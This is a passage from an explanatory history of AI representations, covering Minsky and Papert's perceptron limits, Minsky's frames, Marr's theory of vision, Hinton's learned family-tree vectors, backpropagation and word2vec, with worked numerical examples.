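A figure is connected if one can get from any part of it to any other without leaving it. Three long horizontal bars, one above another, show why tests with a limited range cannot detect this. At each end, a short upright piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both pieces go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, all three bars are connected, so connectedness here is the exclusive-or of the two ends.

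No test covers both ends, so moving the left piece from up to down changes the total by the same amount wherever the right piece is. If both pieces start up, moving either one down must raise the total above the threshold. Moving both down raises it even further, so the perceptron wrongly accepts a figure with a loose bar.

Tests that can look at widely scattered squares do better, but no fixed number of squares per test is enough for pictures of every size. Minsky and Papert report that on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, some tests would have to look at many hundreds of squares each.

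Perceptrons can easily check other properties of whole figures, such as convexity. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A perceptron can check this with tests that each look at only three squares, two black ones and the square halfway between them. If no test finds a white square in the middle, the figure is convex.

Connectedness is also easy for a program that works step by step. Minsky and Papert describe one that scans the picture, follows the edges it meets, and only has to remember two positions at a time. For a picture of about a million squares, that takes little more than 40 bits of working memory. The perceptron has difficulty because it carries out all its tests independently and can only add up the results.

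### Two layers and a conjecture

A network with a second layer of units can compute exclusive-or. One unit in the first layer, "either", outputs 1 if the sum of the inputs is above 0. Another, "both", outputs 1 if the sum is above 1. The output unit weights "either" by 1 and "both" by −1, and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.

| Inputs | Sum | "Either" | "Both" | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
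| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The first layer moves both "yes" cases to the point (1, 0) and the "no" cases to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a straight line can now separate the two groups.

Minsky and Papert knew this two years before their book came out. Their 1967 paper gives a two-layer network that computes the parity of any picture with about as many first-layer units as the picture has squares. They were still "quite certain" that deeper geometric properties would remain out of reach for such networks. For connectedness, they conjectured that the number of units would have to approach the number of closed curves that fit on the grid, which is impractically large. They had no proof, because their method of averaging weights did not work for the inner layer, and they admitted that they did not understand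 these networks very well.

Knowing the right weights for two layers also doesn't provide a way to learn them. The guarantee for Rosenblatt's procedure covers only a single layer of adjustable weights, and researchers took much longer to find a practical way to train the inner layers.

### How researchers read the book

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, and that the machines did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the tasks became harder. They called most of the writing on the subject scientifically worthless. But they said they were not against machines that learn. They thought fast learning needs a suitable structure to start from, and cited Samuel's checkers program as an example of simple weights working well because the features suited the task.

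Many people took the book as proof that neural networks had no future. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retells this as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky are the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, so that programmers can keep the Defense Department's research money. He admits to "some hostility" and to having thought that work on networks was wasting money and effort. He also concedes that the book misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were central to the whole approach, but says that it proved much less than people thought and that more than half of it was about things perceptrons can do. He blames the misreading on a culture in which AI researchers looked for one universal mechanism and so wanted a single verdict on each candidate.

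By then neural networks were popular again. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the book that led the revival, described a small network with more than one layer that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 rounds of training. Papert thought the interesting question was why this task needed so many rounds and which others would need more. He also warned that networks "scale very badly", since nearly all the demonstrations were tiny. This was wrong as a general forecast, because language models have improved greatly as they have grown. The theorems are still true, but they apply to much simpler machines.

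Bottou (2017), in *Foreword, Perceptrons*, asks what Minsky and Papert understood that the researchers of the 1960s had missed, and suspects that it is still missing from deep learning. He thinks that whether their book killed research on perceptrons is the wrong question.

### Frames

Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed representing common-sense knowledge in frames rather than in a network of weights or a list of logical sentences. A frame is a data structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. (It is unrelated to the frame problem in logic.) Its upper levels contain what is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots, which Minsky called terminals, for the details of a particular case. A slot can require its contents to meet conditions, such as being a person. It usually also has a default value, which the system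 assumes until it finds something better. For example, someone who hears that John kicked a ball will probably imagine a ball of a certain size and colour, but can easily change the picture after learning more.

Minsky took one of his main examples from Eugene Charniak's 1972 thesis on how people understand children's stories. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that she wants to buy Jack a present and has no money, although the words "present" and "money" never occur. Part of Minsky's party frame looks like this:

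| Slot | Condition or default | After Jane's story |
|---|---|---|
| Present | must please the host; bought and gift-wrapped; no default | a kite, perhaps |
| Clothes | Sunday best | default remains |
| Games | hide and seek; pin the tail on the donkey | default remains |
| Food | cake, ice cream, soda, hot dogs | default remains |

The invitation retrieves the party frame from memory. The frame's slot for the present has no default, so the system has to look for something to fill it. The frame also includes questions that usually come up, such as whether the host will like the present and where to get the money. Jane's wondering matches the first question, so the kite fills the slot for the present. A separate frame for piggy banks includes shaking as a way of getting money out. If no sound means no money, the question of how to pay for the kite remains open.

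A friend then tells Jane that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. The friend has just mentioned Jack's old kite, but "it" must mean the new one. According to Minsky, "take it back" matches a slot in a frame for buying presents, and that slot already refers to the present.

If a frame does not fit, the system can look for an explanation before rejecting the frame. Something that looks like a chair but is much too small may be a toy, and a table with only three visible legs may have a chair in front of the fourth. If the system finds no explanation, it follows links between similar frames to find a replacement, and keeps as many of the filled slots as it can. Minsky also wanted some slots to accept poor matches, to varying degrees, so that a system could make some sense of a badly formed sentence.

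Minsky wrote that he was "pretending to have a unified, coherent theory". He often described a structure without specifying the process that would use it, and said little about how the system would attach values to slots. The party example shows what a program would have to know but is not evidence that a program could choose the right frame from thousands.

### Minsky's objections to logic

In an appendix to the same paper, Minsky attacked the separation of knowledge into propositions and general rules of inference. This separation was the basis of the Advice Taker. His main complaint was that a logical system has no good way to represent when it should not draw a conclusion. If a programmer tells it not to cross the road when a car is coming, it cannot wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there will usually be no such proof. PLANNER, a programming language of the time, allowed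 a more practical approach, in which a program could try for a limited time to prove that a car was coming, and cross if it failed.

Adding axioms about relevance does not help, because ordinary logic is monotonic. The new axioms would leave all the irrelevant theorems in place and add "annoying statements about their irrelevance". Like Bar-Hillel, Minsky pointed out that nearness is not strictly transitive. He wanted to tell a system to apply transitivity for, say, three steps and then stop unless there was a good reason to continue.

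Minsky did not consider consistency a virtue in a system that is still learning. People hold inconsistent beliefs and cope by noticing trouble and avoiding it. He told of a mathematician who was warned that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who answered that he would not take that step. Minsky accepted that thinking needs something like deduction, but he expected it to develop from matching and filling slots.

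Logicists replied that frames could be rewritten in logic. Patrick Hayes, who had worked on the situation calculus with McCarthy, argued in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) that most of the frame notation was a new way of writing parts of the predicate calculus. The slot for the present, for example, becomes a sentence with variables:

party(x) → there is a y such that present(y,x) and pleases(y,host(x))

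Filling the slot then means finding a y that makes the conditions true. Defaults need non-monotonic logics, which were developed in the following years, because a system must withdraw its assumption that Jane will wear her Sunday best if new information shows that she is coming in a pirate costume. Logicists extended logic to fill the real gap that Minsky had found.

The translation preserves the facts about parties in a frame, but it omits when to retrieve the frame, which slot to fill first and when to give up. Minsky thought that knowledge of how to use facts had to be closely tied to the facts themselves. McCarthy could answer that the Advice Taker's procedures for choosing premises were meant to supply this knowledge.

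### Combining symbols and networks

Minsky returned to both subjects when neural networks were popular again. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991, Minsky (1990) argued that AI needs both symbolic and connectionist (neural network) parts. Symbolic programs were good at planning towards goals, analysing sentences and reasoning about causes. But their rules applied only to exact matches, so they could not use a near miss or an analogy. Networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving similar cases, but bad at keeping track of parts and their relations.

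Minsky did not think a measure of similarity was enough by itself. Two armchairs of the same shape are equivalent for someone who wants to sit down, but not for someone who has to carry one upstairs. A system that represents them as vectors has to emphasise different features for each purpose. Even a network with very little built-in structure contains assumptions about what counts as similar.

Minsky's solution was to represent the same thing in several ways and let other parts of the system manage those representations. On hearing that Mary gave Jack a book, a person may picture the scene, recall what usually happens when people give things, and guess at Mary's motives. If one way of thinking fails, the person can switch to another. Likewise, if two rules in a program conflict, the program could ignore both and look for a method that worked in a similar case.

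Some of the limits Minsky saw in networks no longer hold. He did not expect that networks would generally be able to analyse the nested phrases of natural language, which language models now handle routinely. However, these models have more built-in structure than the uniform networks he criticised, and he had said networks would need more structure.

Minsky considered opacity the most serious limit of neural networks. Other parts of a system cannot access the knowledge in a network's weights, so they cannot reason about it or reuse pieces of it. Researchers can now read some properties from a network's activations with linear probes, but much of what a large network computes is still hard to interpret. Minsky predicted that an opaque network would eventually stop improving unless it could turn its knowledge into distinct concepts with recognisable parts, though he allowed that improvement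 might not stop until the network was "quite large enough for our purposes".

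## Marr's theory of vision, from light intensities to symbols

Minsky and Papert invited David Marr to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1973, where he studied how to get from light intensities to a description of a scene. McCarthy had left this problem to an unspecified routine, and Shakey's builders had made it easier with plain paint and careful lighting. Marr wanted a theory that would work for ordinary scenes. He died in 1980, aged 35, and his book came out two years later.

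In *Vision*, Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit. For example, the number thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. It is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in decimal, or a power of two in binary, while Roman numerals make multiplication very hard. Every representation makes some information easy to use and other information hard to recover, so the choice of representation affects how easily a system can perform later operations.

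### Three levels of analysis

Marr thought that nobody fully understands a machine that processes information until they can explain it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register. Its computational theory covers what the machine computes and why. It adds prices, because addition fits what shoppers expect. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. According to Marr, these conditions define addition. (Strictly, a few stranger operations also satisfy them, such as the cube root of x³ + y³.)

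The same levels apply to a visual system that looks for edges:

| Level | Cash register | Finding edges |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory: what and why | addition, because it fits the rules of buying | places where brightness changes, because they often mark physical boundaries |
| Representation and algorithm: how | decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | a grid of numbers, filtered and then searched for changes of sign |
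| Hardware: in what | gears or transistors | nerve cells or a silicon chip |

Marr took some time to settle on the number of levels. His working paper *Visual Information Processing* had four, and *Representing Visual Information* (Marr, 1977) named only two, the computational theory and the algorithm. But he always gave priority to the computational theory. In *Vision* he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, without aerodynamics.

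Marr used the levels to criticise other research in AI. He thought researchers too often treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, and then had to run the program to find out whether it could handle a new case. He also considered Minsky's frames, and the property lists McCarthy had planned to use in the Advice Taker, to be programming mechanisms rather than representations. In his view, a representation needed a definite scope, so that one could state what it could and could not describe, and nobody had worked this out for frames.

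### Three stages of representation

Marr's theory also has three stages, which are successive descriptions of a scene. Each stage needs an explanation at all three levels.

| Stage | What it makes explicit | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Primal sketch | changes of brightness in the image and their arrangement | edges, bars, blobs, ends of lines, groups |
| 2½-D sketch | the visible surfaces, as seen from the viewer's position | distance and orientation at each point, and lines where these jump |
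| 3-D model | the shapes of objects, independent of the viewer's position | axes with simple volumes attached, arranged in a hierarchy |

The 3-D model describes each part relative to the object. A cat's tail may be to the left or right of its body in the image, depending on where the viewer stands, but it is always at the same end of the cat. A model of a person might start with one axis for the whole body, then add axes for the trunk, head and limbs, and then for the parts of each arm.

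In a lecture that influenced Marr, Elizabeth Warrington described patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the left parietal lobe often could not name an object or explain its use, but they could show that they understood its shape, even from an odd angle. Patients with damage on the right side could recognise a bucket from the side, but when they saw one from above, they insisted that it was not a bucket. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape separately from its use, and that vision alone can work out the shape, even when the object is not recognised. Many programs of the time instead relied on knowledge about objects to interpret an image. One of them identified a black blob in a picture of an office as a telephone, using stored knowledge that desks have telephones on them and that telephones are black.

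### From brightness values to zero-crossings

The input to the primal sketch is a grid of brightness values. Suppose one row of pixels is

10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50.

The differences between neighbouring pixels are 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 40, −40, 0. These second differences change from positive to negative between the third and fourth pixels, where the brightness jumps. Marr called such a change of sign a zero-crossing. If the three brighter pixels were 30 instead of 50, the second differences would be 0, 20, −20, 0. The zero-crossing would stay in the same place but be less steep, so its slope indicates the contrast.

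In a two-dimensional image, the Laplacian (∇²) adds the horizontal and vertical second derivatives, which are the continuous version of second differences. It has no preferred direction, so one calculation finds brightness changes at any angle.

Before applying the Laplacian, the system blurs the image with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights for averaging each pixel with its neighbours. A simple version gives each pixel a weight of ½ and the pixels on either side ¼ each. The row above then becomes 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, with second differences of 10, 10, −10, −10. The zero-crossing is still between the third and fourth pixels. The blur removes details much smaller than the width of the bell, and of all blurs, the Gaussian is the least likely to introduce changes that were not in the original image.

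For an image I and a Gaussian G, the result is ∇²(G ∗ I), where ∗ stands for the averaging. Marr and his student Ellen Hildreth combined the two steps into a single filter, ∇²G, whose profile looks like a Mexican hat. Some cells in the retina respond in a similar way. On-centre cells fire when light falls on the middle of their small patch of the image, and off-centre cells fire when the middle is dark. At a zero-crossing, on-centre cells are active on one side and off-centre cells on the other, so Marr suggested that a unit connected to both could detect the crossing by acting as an "and" gate, like the one McCulloch and Pitts described.

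More than one filter is needed because some changes in brightness are gradual, like the edge of a soft shadow, and others are sharp, like a scratch. Suppose the brightness rises evenly from 10 to 50, with at least three more pixels of 10 before the rise and three of 50 after it. The next table compares second differences between neighbouring pixels with coarser ones between pixels three places apart.

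| Brightness | 10 | 18 | 26 | 34 | 42 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pixels | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Pixels three apart | 24 | 16 | 8 | −8 | −16 | −24 |

The fine comparison gives a stretch of zeros, while the coarse one gives a clear zero-crossing in the middle of the rise. Marr therefore used Gaussians of several widths.

Zero-crossings can also occur where there is no edge, as the University of Edinburgh's *Zero Crossing Detector* points out. The row 10, 10, 30, 30, 50, 50 has two steps, but its second differences are 20, −20, 20, −20, which change sign three times. The extra change is between the two pixels with value 30, where the brightness is constant.

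### From zero-crossings to BLOB, EDGE and BAR

For this reason Marr avoided the word "edge" for zero-crossings. A zero-crossing is a property of a filtered image, whereas an edge is usually something in the world, such as the rim of a cup or the border of a shadow. To infer edges from zero-crossings, the system compares filters of different sizes. If filters of at least two neighbouring sizes have a zero-crossing with the same position and orientation, the system attributes them to a single physical cause. If a large filter detects a change that the smaller ones cannot account for, the system records a separate cause, as when a pond has sharp ripples on its surface and blurred weeds at the bottom.

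The system then writes a record for each item it has found. These three come from an image of 320 by 320 pixels:

| | BLOB | EDGE | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 146, 21 | 184, 23 | 118, 134 |
| Orientation | 105 | 128 | 128 |
| Contrast | 76 | −25 | −25 |
| Length | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Width | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Marr argued that people see the combined description rather than the separate filter outputs. Part of his evidence was a portrait of Abraham Lincoln made of large square blocks. Viewers have to squint to see the face, even though the larger filters detect it all the time. Marr explained that the sharp borders of the blocks account for what the larger filters detect, so the visual system records only the blocks. When Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the intermediate levels of detail, the link between the borders and the larger filters' output disappeared, and viewers saw Lincoln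 behind a grid.

The system then groups the items into larger ones, such as a row of blobs that forms a line. Marr called the items it groups primitives or place tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of a language model. Kent Stevens studied this process with patterns made by laying a set of random dots over a slightly rotated copy of itself, in which people see a swirl. Stevens's algorithm connects each dot to its near neighbours with imaginary lines, counts the lines in each range of directions, and chooses the most common direction. It needs no information about the pattern as a whole.

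In another experiment, Stevens laid the original dots over two copies, one rotated and one expanded. People saw no pattern until he made one of the three sets much brighter, and then they saw only the pattern formed by the two dim sets. Marr took this as proof that the visual system compares symbolic descriptions of the dots rather than raw intensities. Dots can also form a swirl with small squares or short lines if they are similar enough, whereas a logic program would require an exact match.

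### How early vision becomes symbolic

Marr held from the start that vision becomes symbolic at an early stage. In *On the Purpose of Low-level Vision* (1974), he proposed that the first steps of vision should encode all the useful information in an image with a vocabulary of very simple symbols, and that later processes should have access only to this description. His reason was that the first steps could then run almost on their own, and later ones would not have to express every test in terms of the original intensities. The 1977 memo defines vision as "the construction of efficient symbolic descriptions from images of the world".

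In *Vision*, Marr wrote that zero-crossings are a natural way of moving from an analogue representation, such as an array of intensities, to a "discrete, symbolic representation". In an imaginary conversation at the end of the book, he added that "vision goes symbolic almost immediately".

He also thought that this step probably loses no information, based on a theorem that B. F. Logan published in 1977. The theorem concerns signals whose frequencies all lie within one octave, so the highest is at most twice the lowest. Under certain technical conditions, the positions of the zero-crossings determine the whole signal except for its overall size. The size is lost because doubling every value leaves the zeros where they are. The proof depends on showing that such a signal crosses zero at least as often as one would have to sample it to reconstruct it.

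Marr admitted that the theorem was not strong enough for his purpose. It applies to one-dimensional signals, while images have two dimensions. His filter also passes a band wider than one octave, about 1.25 octaves by one measure and 1.8 by another. But the visual system could also use the slopes of the zero-crossings, and experiments by Keith Nishihara suggested that positions and slopes together might be enough to reconstruct a filtered image. Mathematicians later called the general idea the Marr conjecture. According to the book *Wavelets*, Stéphane Mallat's precise version of it led to a remarkably effective algorithm but is not correct in general.

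Even if the conjecture were true, Marr's primal sketch would not be fully symbolic in the way McCarthy's programs are, because its records combine symbols, such as the label BLOB, with graded quantities, such as the contrast of 76. The records would need many such numbers to preserve all the information in an image.

### Assumptions in place of rules of inference

Many different arrangements of surfaces and lights could produce the same intensities, so an image alone does not determine the scene. Marr's later processes use assumptions about the physical world to select one arrangement. The assumptions in the table are his, and the exceptions illustrate how each can fail.

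| Process | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Combining filters | matching zero-crossings have one cause | a shadow falls exactly along a painted line |
| Depth from two eyes | each item in one eye's image matches one item in the other's | two twigs line up for one eye only |
| Shape from motion | the moving object is rigid | a flag waves in the wind |
| Orientation from texture | surface markings are uniform in size and spacing | pebbles get smaller along a flat beach |

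These processes are not truth-preserving. In the shadow example, the zero-crossings match, but the conclusion that they have one cause is false. A logician could reply that the assumption is a hidden premise, and that the conclusion would follow if the premise were true. Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman proved a theorem of this sort for motion, which shows that if an object is rigid, its shape can be recovered from its changing images. But the Advice Taker would store such a premise as a sentence, so a person could add to it or remove it. In Marr's theory the assumption is part of the procedure, and the viewer cannot switch it off. Someone who looks at a textured ceiling with one eye through a narrow tube will soon see the visible patch as facing them squarely, even though they know it does not.

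Marr wanted assumptions that are true of the world in general, unlike the assumption that a black blob on a desk is a telephone. He claimed that for the right processes one could prove that they would always work in the real world. But he warned that few of the assumptions on his list were certain. He saw no way to decide by thought alone what was safe to assume about texture and the contours of surfaces. These were questions about the statistics of the visual world, and he expected researchers to answer them by building fast machines and finding out which tricks worked.

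### Graded depth in the 2½-D sketch

The 2½-D sketch is the part of Marr's theory that fits the common summary of early AI as symbols and rules least well. The sketch stores the distance to the surface and the surface's orientation at each point. Marr drew the orientation as a needle whose direction shows which way the surface slants. The needle has zero length when the surface faces the viewer squarely and gets longer as the surface slants away. It is a vector of two numbers, which Marr wrote as (p, q).

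Distance and orientation must agree, and calculus relates them. If a surface slopes away from the viewer, adding up the small changes in distance along the slope gives the total change. The addition must stop where one object ends and a more distant one begins, so the sketch also contains lines marking these jumps. The system needs both the discrete lines and the graded quantities between them. The information is therefore more graded than in the primal sketch, until the 3-D model divides the scene into distinct parts.

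Marr thought people represent the orientation of surfaces accurately but their distance only roughly. They can judge a surface's orientation to within a degree or two, but are poor at comparing the distances of surfaces in different parts of a scene. He admitted that hardly anyone had tested the 2½-D sketch in experiments and that it might not exist in the form he proposed. Researchers have since used simple classifiers to recover depth from the activations of some modern vision models, which is compatible with a representation like the 2½-D sketch.

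Although he used vectors for surfaces, Marr rejected recognising objects by their position in a space of features. Its proponents had hoped that measurements of objects of the same type would form clusters, like the days and fruits in the invented word vectors. Marr thought the visual world was too complex for this, because the same object gives very different measurements in different light or from a different angle. Even with handwritten digits, he found almost no feature that every example of a numeral must have. A 5 can gradually turn into a 6 as a corner disappears and a gap narrows.

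Marr saw two possible solutions, a more complicated decision method or a better representation. For vision he preferred the second, and he designed the representation by hand. Later networks that learn their image filters from data also depend on a better representation, but they use it to produce the kind of feature space he had abandoned.

### Edelman's objection to a single description

The psychologist Shimon Edelman questioned Marr's view of what vision is for, which started from the everyday answer that to see is to know what is where by looking. In *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, Edelman (2012) argued that no single list of the objects in a natural scene is correct for every viewer. When people divide photographs into regions that belong together, each person produces a different description.

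Marr agreed with part of this. He had asked whether a nose is an object, whether a head is still one when it is attached to a body, and what to make of a man on horseback. He wrote that all of these can be objects if one wants to think of them that way. He therefore gave up on dividing an image directly into objects and made describing surfaces the goal of early vision, because a surface has a distance and an orientation whether or not anyone has decided which object it belongs to.

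Edelman argued that this does not solve the problem, because a complete list of the position, orientation and reflectance of every patch of surface would be as hard to interpret as the original grid of intensities. A list of named objects would not be enough either, since it would not help someone who needs something to swat a fly with. Edelman thought vision should instead extract what matters for the viewer's goals and abilities, mainly by finding similarities to things seen before. He added that none of the computer vision methods that worked in 2012 tried to reconstruct the scene before recognising what was in it.

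That last point counts against the idea that recognition requires the 3-D model. Reconstruction can still be useful, because a robot reaching around a cup needs to know where the surfaces are. In his foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Ullman acknowledged the impressive results of methods that store how objects look from different angles, but thought that a broader range of tasks, such as recognising actions, would also require 3-D models.

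### Dead ends and the defence of the three levels

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow is more critical. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), he described zero-crossings, blobs and the 2½-D sketch as "dead ends of computer vision", and blamed Marr's method of starting with a theory of the problem. He accepted that this method can work for simple problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival times at the two ears, long before anyone found such circuits in owls' brains. But the problem of recognising an object is hard even to state, and the methods that succeeded learned from large datasets.

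Pillow's account of how machines came to recognise objects is largely right, but "dead ends" is too strong for the work on edges. Ullman credits Marr and Hildreth with a systematic approach to edge detection that the popular Canny edge detector later used.

Pillow also objected to the three levels themselves. He thought that Marr undervalued the study of algorithms and hardware, and that the levels are hard to separate in a brain, where the connections between cells may be the computation. He also thought the levels classify research poorly, since a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its results back into itself) could belong to any of them. Pillow still credited Marr with promoting computational approaches to vision.

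Marr had anticipated the point about separation. In the conversation that ends his book, the other speaker suggests that nerve cells might be unable to carry out the best method for a task and might use a worse one. Marr agreed that this had probably happened with shape from shading, where exact equations exist but people seem to rely on crude assumptions. He still thought the equations were useful for finding out which shortcut the brain takes. He also pointed out that part of the retina and a silicon chip built for his group both perform the calculation described by the formula ∇²G ∗ I. This would be very hard to see from the cells or the circuit diagram alone.

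Máté Lengyel's companion piece to Pillow's article, *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* (2024), defends the opposite view. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels with Marr, added learning and evolution to them in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012). He placed learning above the computational theory and was sure Marr would have agreed. The addition matters for networks that learn to recognise cats from labelled photographs, because nobody has to write down what makes an image a picture of a cat.

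## Learned word vectors, from Hinton's family trees to word2vec

Marr himself chose what each of his representations would make explicit. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a neural network to find useful features by itself. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) tried this with facts about families, which McCarthy would have written as propositions.

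### Hinton's family trees

Hinton drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations, such as father, wife and aunt, give 104 facts of the form person, relation, person. The network receives the first two terms and must supply the third. For Colin and "aunt", it should output both Margaret and Jennifer.

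| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| Input | 24 for the first person, 12 for the relation |
| Second | 6 for the first person, 6 for the relation |
| Third | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 |
| Output | 24, one for each possible answer |

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and kept four for testing. He did this twice, from different random starting weights, and one network got all four test facts right while the other got three. The test was tiny, but simple association cannot explain the result, because the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers during training. A network that linked people who had appeared together would have got the questions wrong.

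After training, the six second-layer units for the first person encoded useful features that nothing in the input described. One mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with medium activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so Colin and his Italian counterpart had similar vectors, and much of what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton explained that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. The vectors therefore contain only what helps answer these particular questions, which can exclude even obvious facts about a person.

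A logic program could store the rule that a parent's sister is an aunt and apply it to any family. Hinton's network instead combines many small regularities, such as that a husband and wife belong to the same generation. It cannot answer questions about a 25th person without a new input unit and more training. Hinton knew of no general theory of how a system should generalise from examples. He wrote that such a theory would be the "computational level" of learning research, in Marr's sense.

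### Backpropagation

Hinton trained the inner layers by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Backpropagation solves the problem that Rosenblatt's procedure left open by calculating how every weight in every layer affects the error. A unit with weighted total x outputs y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The error for an output unit with target d is ½(y − d)². Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to the unit's total, (y − d) × y × (1 − y). Multiplying this slope by the output of a unit in the layer below gives the slope for the weight between them. Multiplying the same slope by the weight gives the slope for the lower unit's output. If the lower unit feeds several units, the program adds up these results. It then repeats the calculation one layer down. Finally, it moves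 every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when the target is 1. The slope of the error with respect to the unit's total input is −0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.096. If an inner unit with output 0.5 feeds it through a weight of 2, the slope for that weight is −0.096 × 0.5 = −0.048, so the weight should go up. The slope for the inner unit's output is −0.096 × 2 = −0.192, so the weights below that unit should change to raise its output too.

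Unlike Rosenblatt's procedure, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find the best weights. It can stop at a point where every small change increases the error, though Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely caused serious problems. They did not consider backpropagation a plausible model of how brains learn.

### One-hot codes and dense vectors

The input to Hinton's network represents each person as a one-hot vector, a list of 24 numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Like symbols, these vectors don't show which people are similar. The dot product of any two different one-hot vectors is 0 and the distance between them is always √2, so Colin is exactly as far from his sister Charlotte as from any Italian.

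The second layer turns this code into a dense vector, in which most of the numbers are not 0. Since only Colin's input unit is active, each of the layer's six units receives just the weight from that unit, plus a constant. The network in effect looks up Colin's row in a table of weights, which training adjusts. This step turns discrete input into graded values, the reverse of what happens in Marr's primal sketch. The values become discrete again at the output, where Hinton counted a test answer as correct if the right unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it.

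In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a scheme with one unit for each thing a local representation, and note that it is easy to understand and build. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern across many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Six on/off units can form 64 patterns, enough to represent 64 people, whereas a local representation would need 64 units. Random patterns would also save units, but they would not help the network generalise, which requires similar patterns for similar people.

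### Learning from neighbouring words

Hinton had to write his facts by hand, but word vectors can be learned from ordinary text, because words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) describes this approach, called distributional semantics, in which words with related meanings have vectors that are close together.

The older way to build such vectors is to count how often words occur near each other. Suppose "lemon" occurs near "juice" 60 times, near "squeeze" 20 times and near "field" twice, and the counts for "lime" are 30, 10 and 1. The vectors (60, 20, 2) and (30, 10, 1) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, although "lime" is half as common. If "tractor" has the counts (1, 0, 40), its cosine with "lemon" is about 0.06. With real text, these vectors can have one dimension for every word in the vocabulary.

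In 2013 a group at Google published a faster way to learn much shorter vectors and released it as a program called word2vec. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) observed that many language systems still treated words as "atomic units", each identified only by a number in a list. Their skip-gram model learns by using each word in a text to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. It samples the nearer words more often but otherwise ignores word order.

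Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. The model scores a possible neighbour by the dot product of its neighbour vector with the central word's vector. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model would have to compute one for every word in the vocabulary at each step, which is impractical with hundreds of thousands of words or more. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier task called negative sampling. The model only has to distinguish a real neighbour from *k* "noise" words that the program draws at random. Training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

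log σ(u · v) + log σ(−n₁ · v) + … + log σ(−nₖ · v)

Here v is the vector of the central word, u is the neighbour vector of the real neighbour, and n₁ to nₖ are the neighbour vectors of the noise words. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which Hinton's units also used, turns each dot product into a probability that the word is a real neighbour. The sum is large when the model gives the real neighbour a probability near 1 and the noise words probabilities near 0. For a large body of text, two to five noise words per real neighbour are enough. The program draws noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up 8 times as often. It also skips many occurrences of very common words such as "the", which provide little information because they occur near almost every other word.

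### One training step

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the text contains "lemon juice" and the program draws "engine" as its only noise word. The starting vectors for "juice" and "engine" both have a dot product of 0 with the vector for "lemon", so the model gives each word a probability of σ(0) = 0.5. The right probabilities are 1 for "juice" and 0 for "engine", so the error is 0.5 for each.

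The program moves the vector of "lemon" towards that of "juice" and away from that of "engine", in proportion to the errors. It multiplies each change by a learning rate, here 0.025, Mikolov and colleagues' starting rate. The change for "lemon" is 0.025 × (0.5 × (1, −1) − 0.5 × (−1, 1)) = (0.025, −0.025). The program also moves the neighbour vector of "juice" towards "lemon" and that of "engine" away from it.

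| Vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| lemon, as central word | (1, 1) | (1.025, 0.975) |
| juice, as neighbour | (1, −1) | (1.0125, −0.9875) |
| engine, as neighbour | (−1, 1) | (−1.0125, 0.9875) |

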